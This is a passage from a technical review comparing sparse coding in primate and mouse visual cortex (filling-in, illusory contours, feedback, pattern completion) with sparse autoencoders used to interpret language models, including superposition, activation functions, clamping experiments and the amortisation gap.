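When a bar reached both sides of the gap, the V1 units showed the same nonlinear rise, and the image rebuilt from their activity contained a complete bar. Completion weakened quickly as the two visible pieces moved out of line, as it does for people. Raman and Sarkar attribute this to sparse coding of natural images combined with feedback from V2. But the middle group of V1 units also received input from two pixels beyond the gap on each side, so their own atoms may have filled in part of the bar without feedback from V2.

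Cells in the part of V1 that represents the blind spot also responded in capuchin monkeys. *Precise visuotopic organization of the blind spot representation in primate V1* (Azzi, Gattass and colleagues, 2015) reports that long moving bars could drive these cells, possibly through signals from beyond the blind spot's borders.

In people, by contrast, two experiments found no sign of filling-in in V1. Urale and colleagues covered one eye and used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect measure of neural activity, while a flickering bar swept across the blind spot. The resulting maps of V1 had a hole that matched the blind spot, although no participant reported seeing the bar split in two. An earlier fMRI experiment had also found no response in that part of V1. Urale and colleagues conclude that filling-in probably depends on areas beyond V1.

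However, they didn't measure filling-in itself, and they point out that a proper test would need a stimulus that reliably produces it and a task to confirm that it occurred. The two methods also measure different things. Most of the human scans divided the brain into cubes 2.3 millimetres wide, about the full thickness of V1, so each measurement pooled all the layers and could easily miss a response confined to some deep cells. Most likely, a minority of V1 cells respond across the blind spot while most of the cells around them do not, which fits neither the symbolic nor the isomorphic theory very well.

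### Predictions from a higher area

A sparse prior alone explains illusory contours poorly. The eye sees that the gap is blank, and the three-pixel model then predicts only 0.03. Something else has to push V1 towards an edge despite the evidence from the eye.

In predictive coding, a higher visual area sends predictions to a lower one and receives the errors in return. These predictions can push the lower area to fill in detail that the eye did not receive. In Rao and Ballard's 1999 model, V2 keeps correcting its prediction until activity in both V1 and V2 stops changing. V1's final estimate of what is causing its input is a compromise between the image and V2's prediction. V2 can make useful predictions because its units cover more of the image than V1's do, so a V2 unit may detect a long edge when each V1 unit covers only a fragment of it.

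Rao and Ballard's network was tiny, with 20 units in its first layer and 32 in its second. Boutin, Franciosini and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse deep predictive coding captures contour integration capabilities*, built a much larger one that combines the two theories, with sparse coding inside each layer and predictive coding between them. The layers minimise these costs:

V1: ½‖x − x̂‖² + (k/2)‖a − â‖² + λ₁(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|)

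V2: ½‖a − â‖² + λ₂(|c₁| + … + |cₘ|)

Here a is V1's code, x̂ is the image rebuilt from it, c is V2's code and â is the V1 code that V2 predicts. Inference within a layer works as in ordinary sparse coding, except that V2's prediction also affects each V1 coefficient. The constant k sets the strength of this feedback. If k is 0, V2 still receives V1's code but can't change it. The same is true of every later stage in a network that only passes signals forward, including a standard sparse autoencoder.

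The three-pixel example shows what feedback adds. Let V1 have only the single-pixel atoms, and move the bar to V2, where one unit predicts equal activity in all three V1 units. Both penalties are 0.1. The table gives the brightness that V1 ends up representing in the middle when the outer pixels are both 1:

| Middle pixel | One layer, with a bar atom | Two layers, k = 0 | Two layers, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
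| Unseen | 0.91 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Seen to be 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.18 |

Without feedback, V1's middle unit does not respond, even though V2 infers a bar. Feedback makes the unit respond when the eye receives no input there, though more weakly than it would to a real bar. The exact numbers depend on the settings, but without feedback, a V1 unit that covers only the middle pixel receives no information about the other two.

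Boutin and colleagues trained their network on photographs of natural scenes and, separately, on faces. The first layer learned small edges in both cases. The second learned longer edges from the natural scenes, and curves, eyes, noses and mouths from the faces. Feedback shifted the first layer's activity towards edges that continue one another along a contour, and it helped the network represent noisy images more accurately. Real edges are often faint, blurred or partly hidden, and these results suggest that the brain might fill in detail because it uses context to recover them. A system that does this will sometimes add an edge that isn't there.

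Predictive coding also makes recordings harder to interpret. If V2 predicts an edge but the eye receives no edge, V1's estimate of the edge should rise, but so should the error signal, because the prediction and the input disagree. A V1 cell that responds to an illusory contour could therefore be carrying either the estimate or the error.

### The order in which areas respond

If feedback produces V1's response to illusory contours, higher areas should respond first. Tai Sing Lee and My Nguyen used Kanizsa figures to test this in monkeys. Weil and Rees report that V2 cells responded after 70 to 95 milliseconds and V1 cells after 100 to 200. The response also tends to be stronger in V2. Human imaging studies have found it fairly consistently in V2 but disagree about V1, partly because they used figures of different kinds and sizes.

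*Brightness illusions drive a neuronal response in the primary visual cortex* (2024) reports that V1 cells responded to real gratings after 66 milliseconds on average and to an illusory brightness pattern after 99. According to the paper, either signals from higher areas or extra steps within V1 could cause such a delay, so the delay is not proof of feedback.

Interfering with one area at a time gives stronger evidence. *Spatially selective responses to Kanizsa and occlusion stimuli in human visual cortex* (2018) describes experiments in which magnetic pulses briefly disrupted parts of the human brain. Pulses over an area that responds to whole objects abolished the illusory contour if they came soon after the image appeared, while pulses over early visual cortex did so if they came later. In mice, silencing the lateromedial area (LM), one of the areas above V1, weakened V1's response to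 illusory contours. Together with the V2 timings, these results are good evidence that feedback contributes.

This evidence doesn't show that the feedback carries predictions of the kind Rao and Ballard proposed. George and Hawkins (2009), in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Cortical Micro-circuits*, reproduced illusory contours with belief propagation, a different algorithm in which areas exchange probabilities instead of predictions and errors. Another piece of evidence for predictive coding is that activity in parts of early visual cortex falls while people see an illusory shape, which the theory explains as a successful prediction cancelling the error. *Amodal completion instead of predictive coding can explain activity suppression* (2021) argues that amodal completion can account for the drop instead. In a Kanizsa figure, people complete the discs as well as the illusory triangle, perceiving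 the discs as whole and partly hidden behind it.

### Scene information behind an occluder

In *Scene Representations Conveyed by Cortical Feedback to Early Visual Cortex*, Morgan, Petro and Muckli (2019) looked for feedback in parts of the visual cortex that received the same input from the eye every time. They showed 18 people 24 photographs of scenes, each with a white box over the lower right quarter, and used fMRI to record from the parts of V1 and V2 that represent the box. Since the box never changed, any difference in activity there between scenes had to come from elsewhere in the brain.

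A classifier could identify the scene at rates above chance from the part of V1 that corresponds to the hidden area in 15 of the 18 people, and from the same part of V2 in 13. It could also recognise the category of a scene, such as a beach or a forest, after training only on other scenes, though much less accurately. When Morgan and colleagues excluded measurements from within 2.75 degrees of the edge of the box, the classifier still performed above chance, and no worse than when they removed the same number of measurements at random, so the signal didn't simply leak in from the visible part of the image.

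The V1 activity that identifies the scene could reflect any fact about the visible three quarters, rather than what is behind the box. To test this, Morgan and colleagues asked 47 other people to draw what they expected to find there, averaged the drawings for each scene, and measured the orientations of the lines. Scenes with similar orientations in the drawings tended to produce similar activity in the hidden part of V1, and this predicted the activity better than the scene's category did. Scenes that people drew more consistently were also slightly easier to tell apart, with a correlation of 0.18 in V1. So the feedback seems to include some information about the orientations of expected edges, a feature to which V1 cells respond. The participants saw a white box throughout, so this is amodal completion.

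### Cells that signal an illusory bar

fMRI can't show which cells carry such signals or what they do with them. Shin, Ogando and colleagues (2025), in *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference*, studied both questions in awake mice, a species that can learn to judge the orientation of real edges and then apply this to illusory ones.

In the imaging data, 310 V1 cells responded only to patterns in the central gap of the display. Of these, 21% responded to an illusory bar across the gap, compared with 43% for a real bar. Of the cells that responded to real bars, 55% preferred the same orientation for real and illusory bars.

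But many V1 cells might detect an illusory bar even though their receptive fields lie elsewhere, and a cell that overlaps one of the discs could respond just to that disc. To rule this out, Shin and colleagues designed four images, each with a disc in every quadrant. Each disc had a cut-out that faced either towards the centre or away from it:

| Image | Cut-outs facing the centre | Illusory bar |
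|---|---|---|
| 1 | top left, bottom right | along one diagonal |
| 2 | top right, bottom left | along the other diagonal |
| 3 | top right, bottom right | none |
| 4 | top left, bottom left | none |

The third and fourth images recombine the top and bottom halves of the first two, so every version of each disc appears in exactly one image with a bar and one without. A cell that responds to a single disc will respond to both of those images. A cell that responds to one of the images with a bar, but to neither image without one, must be sensitive to the arrangement of the discs.

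About 4.3% of the cells in layer 2/3, the upper part of V1, met this standard. The team called them IC-encoders, for "illusory contour". When the mice saw a single real line, these cells preferred the orientation of their illusory bar, which suggests that they represent the bar itself and not an error caused by its absence. The experiment can't rule out that an IC-encoder simply combines signals from two opposite discs. However, IC-encoders did not have substantially larger receptive fields than their neighbours, so they probably didn't collect those signals directly from the eye.

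IC-encoders seem to get their input partly from higher visual areas. In 12 other mice, the team recorded spikes in V1 and five higher visual areas at once, and looked for pairs of cells in which a spike in the higher area reliably came very shortly before one in V1. This pattern suggests, but doesn't prove, a direct excitatory connection. IC-encoders had substantially more of these likely connections than segment responders, the cells that respond to individual discs.

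To find out where the illusory bar first appears, the team trained a classifier to identify the four images from V1 activity, then tested it on V1 responses to new images that contained real edges. Each new image had as many pixels in common with one of the bar images as with one of the images without a bar. If V1 represented only the pixels, the classifier should have chosen these two equally often. In the spike recordings, it chose the bar image 51% of the time and the image without a bar 22% of the time.

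Layer 2/3 showed this bias, but layer 4, which receives most of the input from the eyes, did not. This would be expected if the signal comes from higher visual areas, although the layer 4 data came from only two mice. The bias in layer 2/3 disappeared when the team removed the IC-encoders' activity from the classifier's input, but not when it removed the segment responders' activity. A new classifier that used only the IC-encoders, about 30 of the nearly 2,000 cells in a typical session, still showed the bias.

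### Recreating the pattern with light

Shin and colleagues then tested whether IC-encoders affect the rest of V1. They used mice whose neurons fire in response to laser light and identified the IC-encoders from their responses to the images. With no image on the screen, they then stimulated about 18 IC-encoders at a time with the laser while recording from cells more than 50 micrometres from any target, too far away for the light to activate them directly.

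A classifier trained on responses to the real images matched this activity to the image with the corresponding illusory bar 40% of the time on average, compared with 25% by chance. When the mouse saw a real image, the classifier was only 48% accurate using the same kind of cells, so the light recreated much of what the classifier could read from those cells. Stimulating a similar number of segment responders had no such effect. Neuroscientists call this pattern completion, in which activating part of a familiar pattern of activity brings back more of it.

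As a control, the team stimulated cells that responded to just one of the images *without* a bar, and so were also selective for an arrangement of discs. This was much less effective at recreating the response to the cells' image, even when the team matched the two groups of cells in number and selectivity. The effect therefore depends on what the cells signal as well as on their selectivity.

In two further mice, the team stimulated V1 while imaging the higher areas as well. Shin and colleagues conclude that segment responders send information up to those areas, while IC-encoders spread the inferred bar within V1. The median results support the second half of this better than the first:

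| Stimulated V1 cells | Cells the classifier read | Matching bar image chosen | Reliably above chance (25%)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IC-encoders | other V1 cells | 37% | yes |
| Segment responders | other V1 cells | 23% | no |
| IC-encoders | higher areas | 27.5% | no |
| Segment responders | higher areas | 27.8% | barely (p = 0.046) |

In the higher areas, the two kinds of cell had almost identical effects. One result was statistically significant and the other was not, but that comparison included twice as many groups of segment responders as of IC-encoders. The contrast within V1 is much clearer.

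### Prior, feedback and pattern completion

A sparse prior, feedback and pattern completion can all fill a gap, but the sparse prior has the least direct experimental support. It can explain why a cell near the blind spot responds disproportionately when a bar appears on both sides, but so can a simple threshold, and none of these experiments changed how sparse the activity was to see whether filling-in changed too. Unlike feedback, a sparse prior also can't explain how a V1 cell with a small receptive field responds to discs outside that field. The evidence for feedback comes from several species and methods.

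The light experiments give strong causal evidence for pattern completion, but basic sparse coding does not include it. In the locally competitive algorithm, units with similar atoms suppress each other, so activating a unit for a bar should suppress other units that could help represent the same bar. Shin and colleagues found that stimulating IC-encoders first excited cells that respond to the matching image, more than it excited other cells, and then suppressed the surrounding population for a longer period. V1 seems to combine competition with excitation between cells whose patterns belong together, much as Capparelli and colleagues' model does with its long-range connections.

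The excitation may not be entirely local. In a two-layer model such as Boutin and colleagues', activating some V1 units would raise V2's estimate of a contour, and V2's prediction would then activate other V1 units without any excitatory connections inside V1. Shin and colleagues' main evidence against this route is that stimulating IC-encoders produced no reliable pattern in the higher areas. But that result comes from only 11 groups of cells in two mice, and the method also barely detected the effect of stimulating segment responders. Silencing the higher areas while stimulating the IC-encoders would be a better test. If the pattern still appeared in the rest of V1, the connections within V1 would be enough to complete it.

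## How do sparse autoencoders apply dictionary learning to artificial networks?

Neuroscientists proposed sparse coding as a theory of what cells do, while engineers developed much the same mathematics to process signals. Researchers later applied this mathematics to the activity inside language models.

### From signal processing to language models

In 1993 Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang published matching pursuit, a quick way to find a sparse code when the dictionary is fixed. It picks the atom that best matches the signal, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats on what is left. With the atoms d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example, the input (0.6, 0.8) takes one step. But the method is greedy: it chooses the best next atom without checking which combination is best overall. The input (1, 1) is just d₁ + d₂, but d₃ matches it best, with a dot product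 of 1.4. Matching pursuit starts with d₃ and then uses small amounts of both other atoms to correct the error.

K-SVD, which Michal Aharon and colleagues published in 2006, also learns the dictionary. Like Olshausen and Field's program, it alternates between finding codes and improving atoms, but it updates the atoms one at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces sparse autoencoders to both this engineering work and the experiments on natural images.

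All these methods search for a new code for every input, which is slow. In *Fast Inference in Sparse Coding Algorithms with Applications to Object Recognition*, Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun (2008) sped this up by training an encoder along with the dictionary. The encoder is a fixed function that predicts the code in one pass. LeCun's group at the Courant Institute describes the result as a kind of autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input.

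Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, built a better encoder by copying the structure of a standard search algorithm but stopping after a few steps. They trained the encoder on image patches paired with their optimal codes. With four times as many atoms as pixels, one step of this encoder was as accurate as 35 steps of FISTA, a fast conventional algorithm. Each step lets units inhibit one another, which the simpler one-pass encoder used in standard sparse autoencoders can't do. Researchers still use encoders like Gregor and LeCun's, for example in *Accelerating Hierarchical Sparse Predictive Coding with Hybrid Amortized Inference* (2026).

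Olshausen helped bring dictionary learning to language models. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which he and LeCun co-wrote, studied BERT, an early transformer (the type of network behind today's language models). BERT represents each word at each layer as a list of 768 numbers, called activations. The team applied sparse coding in its original sense to these activations instead of pixels. They learned one overcomplete dictionary for all 12 layers and used FISTA to find the codes.

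One atom came to represent the verb "left," meaning departed. In layer 4, its coefficient alone separated the verb from other uses of "left" about as accurately as a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech. This example covers only one word and one atom, but BERT's 768 individual dimensions had no clear meanings.

### The superposition hypothesis

Many neurons in language models are polysemantic: they appear to respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network stores more features than it has neurons. It stores them as overlapping directions, which are patterns of activation across a whole layer. A feature with value f and direction w adds f times w to the layer's activations, and the contributions of all the features present add up.

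When a network represents more features than it has neurons, the features can't each have their own neuron, and their directions can't all be perpendicular, so measuring one feature picks up some of the others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) points out that this interference can be small, because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

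"Toy Models of Superposition" demonstrated superposition in tiny networks trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the networks kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the networks stored all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon.

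This depends on sparseness. Suppose five features are represented by the five directions of a regular pentagon, with neighbouring directions 72 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, with the value 1, the readings along the five directions are 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. A threshold of 0.31 removes all the false readings. But if two features that are not neighbours are both active, each gives a reading of only 0.19, while the absent feature between them gives 0.62. This false reading is one of Földiák's "ghost" items. If the features occur independently and each is absent 90% of the time, two or more are present in only about 8% of inputs, so such errors are rare.

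If the hypothesis is right, a layer's activations are a sparse weighted sum of directions from an overcomplete set, which is how Olshausen and Field described an image patch. Elhage and colleagues therefore proposed finding that set as one way to deal with superposition. The other two were to build networks without superposition or to change networks so that the set is easier to find. They also drew on compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics that shows when one can recover a sparse list of numbers from fewer measurements than the list has entries. The directions are usually known in compressed sensing but not in a trained network, so researchers have to learn a dictionary.

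Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for all its features, and that dictionary learning can find interpretable directions even when there is no superposition.

### The algorithm

To train a sparse autoencoder, researchers first run a large amount of text through the network and save the activations at one chosen place. A common choice is the residual stream, a running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. The activations for each token (a word or part of a word) form a list of numbers, h.

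The encoder then computes a number for each latent:

pᵢ = uᵢ·h + bᵢ

The learned weights uᵢ measure how well the activations match what latent i detects, and a negative bias bᵢ acts as a threshold. In the original design, the latent's activation zᵢ equals pᵢ if that is positive and 0 otherwise. This function is called a ReLU. The decoder rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of atoms plus a constant c:

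ĥ = c + z₁d₁ + … + zₙdₙ

Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to reduce the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + … + zₙ)

These are the same two terms as in Olshausen and Field's objective, with |u| as the penalty. The atoms usually have a fixed length, for the same reason as in their program.

The researchers also choose n, the number of latents. A bigger dictionary can make finer distinctions, but its size doesn't measure how many features the network has.

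The penalty makes active latents too small, a problem called shrinkage. Suppose only one latent is active, with value z, and its correct value is a. The loss (a − z)² + λz is lowest when z = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a correct value of 1 becomes 0.8, and 0.3 becomes 0.1. The reconstruction is too weak, and faint features lose the largest share of their strength. Lowering λ would reduce the shrinkage but also let more latents become active.

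Later designs separate these two effects. The table shows what three rules do to the encoder outputs 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2:

| Rule | Latent activations | What limits the number of active latents |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0 | a penalty on their total activation |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.4 | 0.9, 0.5, 0, 0 | learned thresholds and a penalty on how many are active |
| TopK, k = 1 | 0.9, 0, 0, 0 | k |

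JumpReLU and TopK leave the surviving values unchanged and do not penalise their size, so they avoid this source of shrinkage. JumpReLU is harder to train because a tiny change in a threshold usually leaves the number of active latents the same. The slope of that count is then zero and can't be used to adjust the threshold, so training uses an approximate slope near the threshold instead. TopK is simpler, but it gives every token the same number of latents, however complicated the token's context is. BatchTopK fixes only the average number of latents per token, and keeps the largest values across the whole batch. If two tokens produce the outputs (0.9, 0.8) and (0.4, 0.3) and the average is one latent per token, it keeps 0.9 and 0.8, both from the first token.

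Gated sparse autoencoders use one calculation to determine whether a latent is active and another to determine how strongly, and they penalise only the first. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at many places in a network, they need about half as many active latents as ungated autoencoders to reconstruct activity with the same accuracy. But people who rated the latents without knowing which design had produced them found the two kinds about equally interpretable, so a more accurate reconstruction is not enough to show that the latents are easier to understand.

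Training for sparseness can also divide features awkwardly between latents. For example, a latent for the word "short" can partly represent the fact that the word starts with S, so the latent for words starting with S stays inactive on "short" even though it should respond. Matryoshka sparse autoencoders reduce this problem by training the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on its own, so it can't rely on more specialised latents elsewhere to represent common properties. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, this cut the rate of such errors on a first-letter test from 0.49 to 0.05, though the reconstruction explained two percentage points less of the variance.

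### What the early dictionaries found

In 2023 two teams, led by Trenton Bricken and Hoagy Cunningham, reported that sparse autoencoders trained on small language models found latents that were easier to interpret than single neurons. Bricken's team used a transformer with one layer. Some of the autoencoder's latents responded to Arabic script or DNA sequences, and others helped predict the next word, such as a biology noun after "the" in a biology text. It was unclear whether the method would work on a model that people used.

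Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, tried it on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through the model:

| Latents | Share dead after training |
|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% |
| 4,194,304 | 35% |
| 33,554,432 | 65% |

The largest dictionary had about 12 million latents that were active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens, and the rest were counted as dead. In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. Together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

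Some latents responded to a concept in many forms. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of the bridge, although the team had trained the dictionary only on text. In a random sample of latents from the smallest dictionary, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer, so they were not just copies of neurons. A random set of 100 latents was also significantly more interpretable on average than a random set of 100 neurons.

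To test whether latents affected the model's behaviour, the team clamped them, holding their activations at a chosen value while the model ran:

| Latent | Clamped to | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 times its maximum | the model described itself as the bridge |
| Errors in code | 3 times its maximum | the model produced an error message for correct code |
| Errors in code | −5 times its maximum | the model gave the output that faulty code would have had without the bug |
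| Addition | 5 times its maximum | the model said that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returned 3 |

These effects match the latents' labels and would be hard to explain if the labels were wrong. But the latents were set far outside their normal range, and they may affect the model differently at ordinary strength. For the addition latent, there is also some evidence at ordinary strength. When the model worked through code that actually added numbers, this latent was among the ten with the largest estimated influence on the output.

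Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI soon trained a dictionary of similar size, applying TopK to GPT-4 with 16 million latents. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in very large dictionaries stopped activating. The team reduced this to 7%, partly by training these dead latents to account for the error the active ones left.

### How researchers use dictionaries in 2026

Researchers who study open models can often use dictionaries that others have already trained. Gemma Scope provides more than 400 sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, Llama Scope provides them for a Llama model, and anyone can browse the latents on the website Neuronpedia. Researchers now use the original design, with its absolute-value penalty, mainly as a baseline for newer ones.

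Barez and colleagues consider sparse autoencoders most useful for exploration, when researchers don't know in advance what they are looking for. If researchers can already name the concept, they can find it more directly with a probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples. Another tool, the crosscoder, learns a shared dictionary for several layers or for two models. Researchers can use a dictionary shared by two models to look for differences between them.

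Researchers also use dictionaries to trace how a network produces an answer. An ordinary sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network but not the calculation that produced them. A transcoder learns to predict the output of part of a layer from its input, using a sparse set of latents. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent at one layer can also contribute to the outputs of later layers. Researchers can use these transcoders to build a replacement for the original network, then graph how the latents influenced one another in producing a particular answer.

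In one 18-layer model, the replacement gave the same top prediction as the original for only about half of the prompts. When analysing a single prompt, researchers add the remaining errors back in and keep the original attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens. The replacement then matches the original exactly on that prompt, but partly because of error terms that nobody has interpreted.

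Graphs made from ordinary sparse autoencoders have the same weakness. Samuel Marks and colleagues found that about 100 latents explained most of a small model's ability to match verbs to their subjects, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. But as Shi and colleagues point out, the model largely stopped working when Marks's team removed the residual stream's error terms.

### Giving a latent a meaning

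Training doesn't label the latents, so researchers usually start interpreting one by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly and looking for what they have in common. When there are millions of latents, researchers leave most of this work to another language model, which writes a description of each latent from the examples. They can check a description by testing how well a model can use it to predict the latent's activation on new text.

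A unit can look simpler than it is if only its strongest activations are examined. In some of Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, a neuron's largest activations nearly all came from one feature, while its weaker activations came from several. Templeton and colleagues therefore sampled about 1,000 activations of all strengths for each of four latents, and had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the text matched the latent's label. Text that activated a latent strongly matched its label almost perfectly, but text that activated it weakly matched less well. The Golden Gate Bridge latent responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks.

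This test shows whether the concept is present when the latent is active. It is harder to tell whether the latent is active whenever the concept is present, because that requires an unbiased sample of texts about the concept.

Researchers can also write new inputs to rule out other explanations. Templeton and colleagues first noticed the code-error latent when it responded to "rihgt", a misspelled variable name in a Python program. It responded to the same mistake in two other programming languages but not to typos in ordinary English, so it wasn't a general typo detector. It also responded to division by zero, so it wasn't limited to typos in code. Yun and colleagues similarly tested an atom that seemed to represent a run of adjectives. Its coefficient was 9.5 for the original sentence, 8.2 when they replaced the adjectives with negative ones, 5.3 when they masked most of them, and 0 for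 an unrelated sentence.

Physiologists characterise cells in much the same way:

| Step | For a latent | For a cell in the visual cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Find what drives it | search a large collection of text | show photographs or gratings and record spikes |
| Rule out other explanations | change or mask words | change the shape, or move a small spot around the receptive field |
| Test its effects | clamp its activation | stimulate it with light |

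Tang and colleagues' cell for the rim of a cat's eye went through the first two steps, and Shin and colleagues' cells for illusory bars went through all three. Researchers working on artificial networks can test far more inputs than an animal could view, get the same response each time they repeat an input, and change one latent without changing the others. Physiologists have the advantage of simpler stimuli. They can vary a grating's orientation or stripe width smoothly and plot the response, but there is no comparable scale for varying the meaning of a sentence.

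A label for what activates a unit can also leave out what suppresses it, as with Karantzas and colleagues' non-sparse cells. A standard latent can't be negative, so if a network represents two different things with opposite directions, the autoencoder needs two latents, and a label for one doesn't describe the other.

Stimulating a neuron with light and clamping a latent differ most in what the experimenter manipulates. Light makes an existing cell fire, and the cell's own connections carry the effect to the rest of the brain. Clamping a latent adds some amount of its atom to the activations of many neurons at once, and the latent may not correspond to any single part of the original network. A successful steering test therefore shows that changing the activations along a direction has effects that fit the label, but the network might not use that direction as a separate unit.

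## Where does a sparse autoencoder's computation differ from sparse coding?

Sparse coding and sparse autoencoders minimise almost the same cost, but they differ in what they describe and in how they arrive at a code:

| | Sparse coding model of V1 | Standard sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Data | patches of photographs | a trained network's activations |
| What a unit is | a nerve cell | a number that researchers calculate |
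| How the code is found | repeated adjustment for each input | one pass through fixed weights |
| Competition | active units inhibit units with overlapping atoms | none, or a limit on how many latents are active |
| Feedback | none in the basic model, from V2 in larger ones | none |
| Context in space and time | long-range connections in some versions | each token encoded separately |
| Sign of activity | coefficients of either sign; real cells can fire below baseline | zero or positive |
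| Do later stages use the code? | yes, later areas receive the cells' spikes | no, the network carries on from its own activations |

On text, the autoencoder is less limited than the context row suggests, because a transformer has already mixed information from earlier tokens into each token's activations. The limit does apply to images. Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators*, point out that a standard latent gives a concept a single number, which can't express where the concept appears. When a handwritten digit moved across the frame, a standard autoencoder kept switching to different latents. Their version, which gives each concept a map of activity, kept the same concepts active and moved the activity within the maps. Researchers can also change the property in the sign row. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*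 (2026) introduces an activation function for features that tend to vary in opposite directions.

The difference in how the code is found is harder to remove.

### One pass through fixed weights

Researchers call a standard autoencoder's encoder amortised because the computation used to train it for inference is shared across all inputs. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines a sparse autoencoder as an amortised approximation to sparse coding, so its output may differ from the best sparse code.

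The three-atom dictionary from the competitive circuit, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), illustrates the difference. If the encoder uses the atoms as its weights and subtracts a threshold of 0.1, then for the input (0.6, 0.8), which equals d₃, the matches are 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and the encoder returns 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. All three units are active, whereas sparse coding used one. The reconstruction is (1.04, 1.42), which is far too large. Half the squared error plus 0.1 times the total activity is 0.50, compared with 0.095 for the sparse code. The difference, about 0.40, is the amortisation gap for this input.

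A real encoder learns its own weights, which can keep two of the units inactive when the input is d₃. With weights (1, −0.75), the first unit gets 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, and weights of (−1.33, 1) do the same for the second.

No choice of weights can make the third unit respond to d₃ while staying silent for d₁ and d₂ at every strength. The unit should be silent for a blank input, so its bias can't be positive. Because d₃ = 0.6d₁ + 0.8d₂, the unit's weighted sum for d₃ is 0.6 times its sum for d₁ plus 0.8 times its sum for d₂. If the sum for d₃ is positive, the sum for d₁ or d₂ must be positive too, and that atom will activate the unit if it is strong enough, whatever the threshold. For example, weights of (1, 1) and a threshold of 1 keep the unit silent for d₁ or d₂ at strength 1 and give an output of 0.4 for d₃ at the same strength. But d₁ at strength 1.5 gives 0.5, and d₃ at strength 0.7 gives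 0.

If neither pixel is negative and the penalty is tiny, the right coefficient for d₃ is the smaller of x₁/0.6 and x₂/0.8, where x₁ and x₂ are the two pixels. The third unit can't calculate this with a single thresholded weighted sum, but two steps are enough. The first unit calculates its output a₁ with the weights above, and then d₃ gets the coefficient (x₁ − a₁)/0.6. This is an example of explaining away, because d₃ accounts only for the part of the first pixel that the first unit doesn't.

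A TopK encoder keeps only the k largest units, so whether one unit stays active depends on all the others. With the atoms as weights and k = 1, the encoder picks the right unit for any one of the three atoms at any strength. With k = 2 and d₃ as the input, it also keeps d₂, at 0.8, because TopK ranks the units without subtracting what the largest unit already explains. BatchTopK autoencoders usually apply a fixed threshold after training, so whether a latent is active again depends only on its own value.

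### How much overlap one pass can tolerate

If all the atoms were at right angles, one pass would be enough. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) note that theory guarantees recovery in one pass only when no two atoms overlap much.

A simple version of the condition assumes that all atoms have length 1, that k of them are active at strength 1, and that no two overlap by more than μ. An inactive atom's match is then at most kμ, and an active atom's is at least 1 − (k − 1)μ. A threshold can therefore separate active from inactive atoms whenever μ is below 1/(2k − 1). This limit is 1 for one active atom, about 0.053 for ten, and about 0.005 for 100.

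Gemma 2 2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically overlap by about 0.02, so with 100 active atoms the guarantee fails even if the atoms are random. But the guarantee covers the worst case, in which the overlaps all add up, to about 2 for atoms at strength 1. Random overlaps have both signs and mostly cancel, so they would typically disturb a match by only about 0.2. With 16,384 atoms and a threshold of 0.75, one pass would be imperfect but usable, missing about 11 of the 100 active atoms and wrongly turning on about three others. Learned atoms are harder to tell apart than random ones because the directions for related concepts may overlap much more.

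### Proofs and measurements of the gap

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that a one-pass encoder must fail on some inputs even when a search could recover every code. They assume that there are more sources than dimensions and that at least two sources can be active together. If the encoder is right for each source alone, source 2's contribution to unit 1's input must bring it to zero or below. When both sources are present, their contributions add up, and unit 1 must still give exactly the strength of source 1, so source 2's contribution must be exactly zero. The same holds for every pair, so each unit would need weights that respond to its own source and ignore all the others, which is impossible with fewer dimensions than sources.

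The theorem is about recovering every possible sparse code exactly. As O'Neill and colleagues explain, it is compatible with older results in which a one-pass encoder recovers *most* randomly drawn codes, and it doesn't establish how large the errors are.

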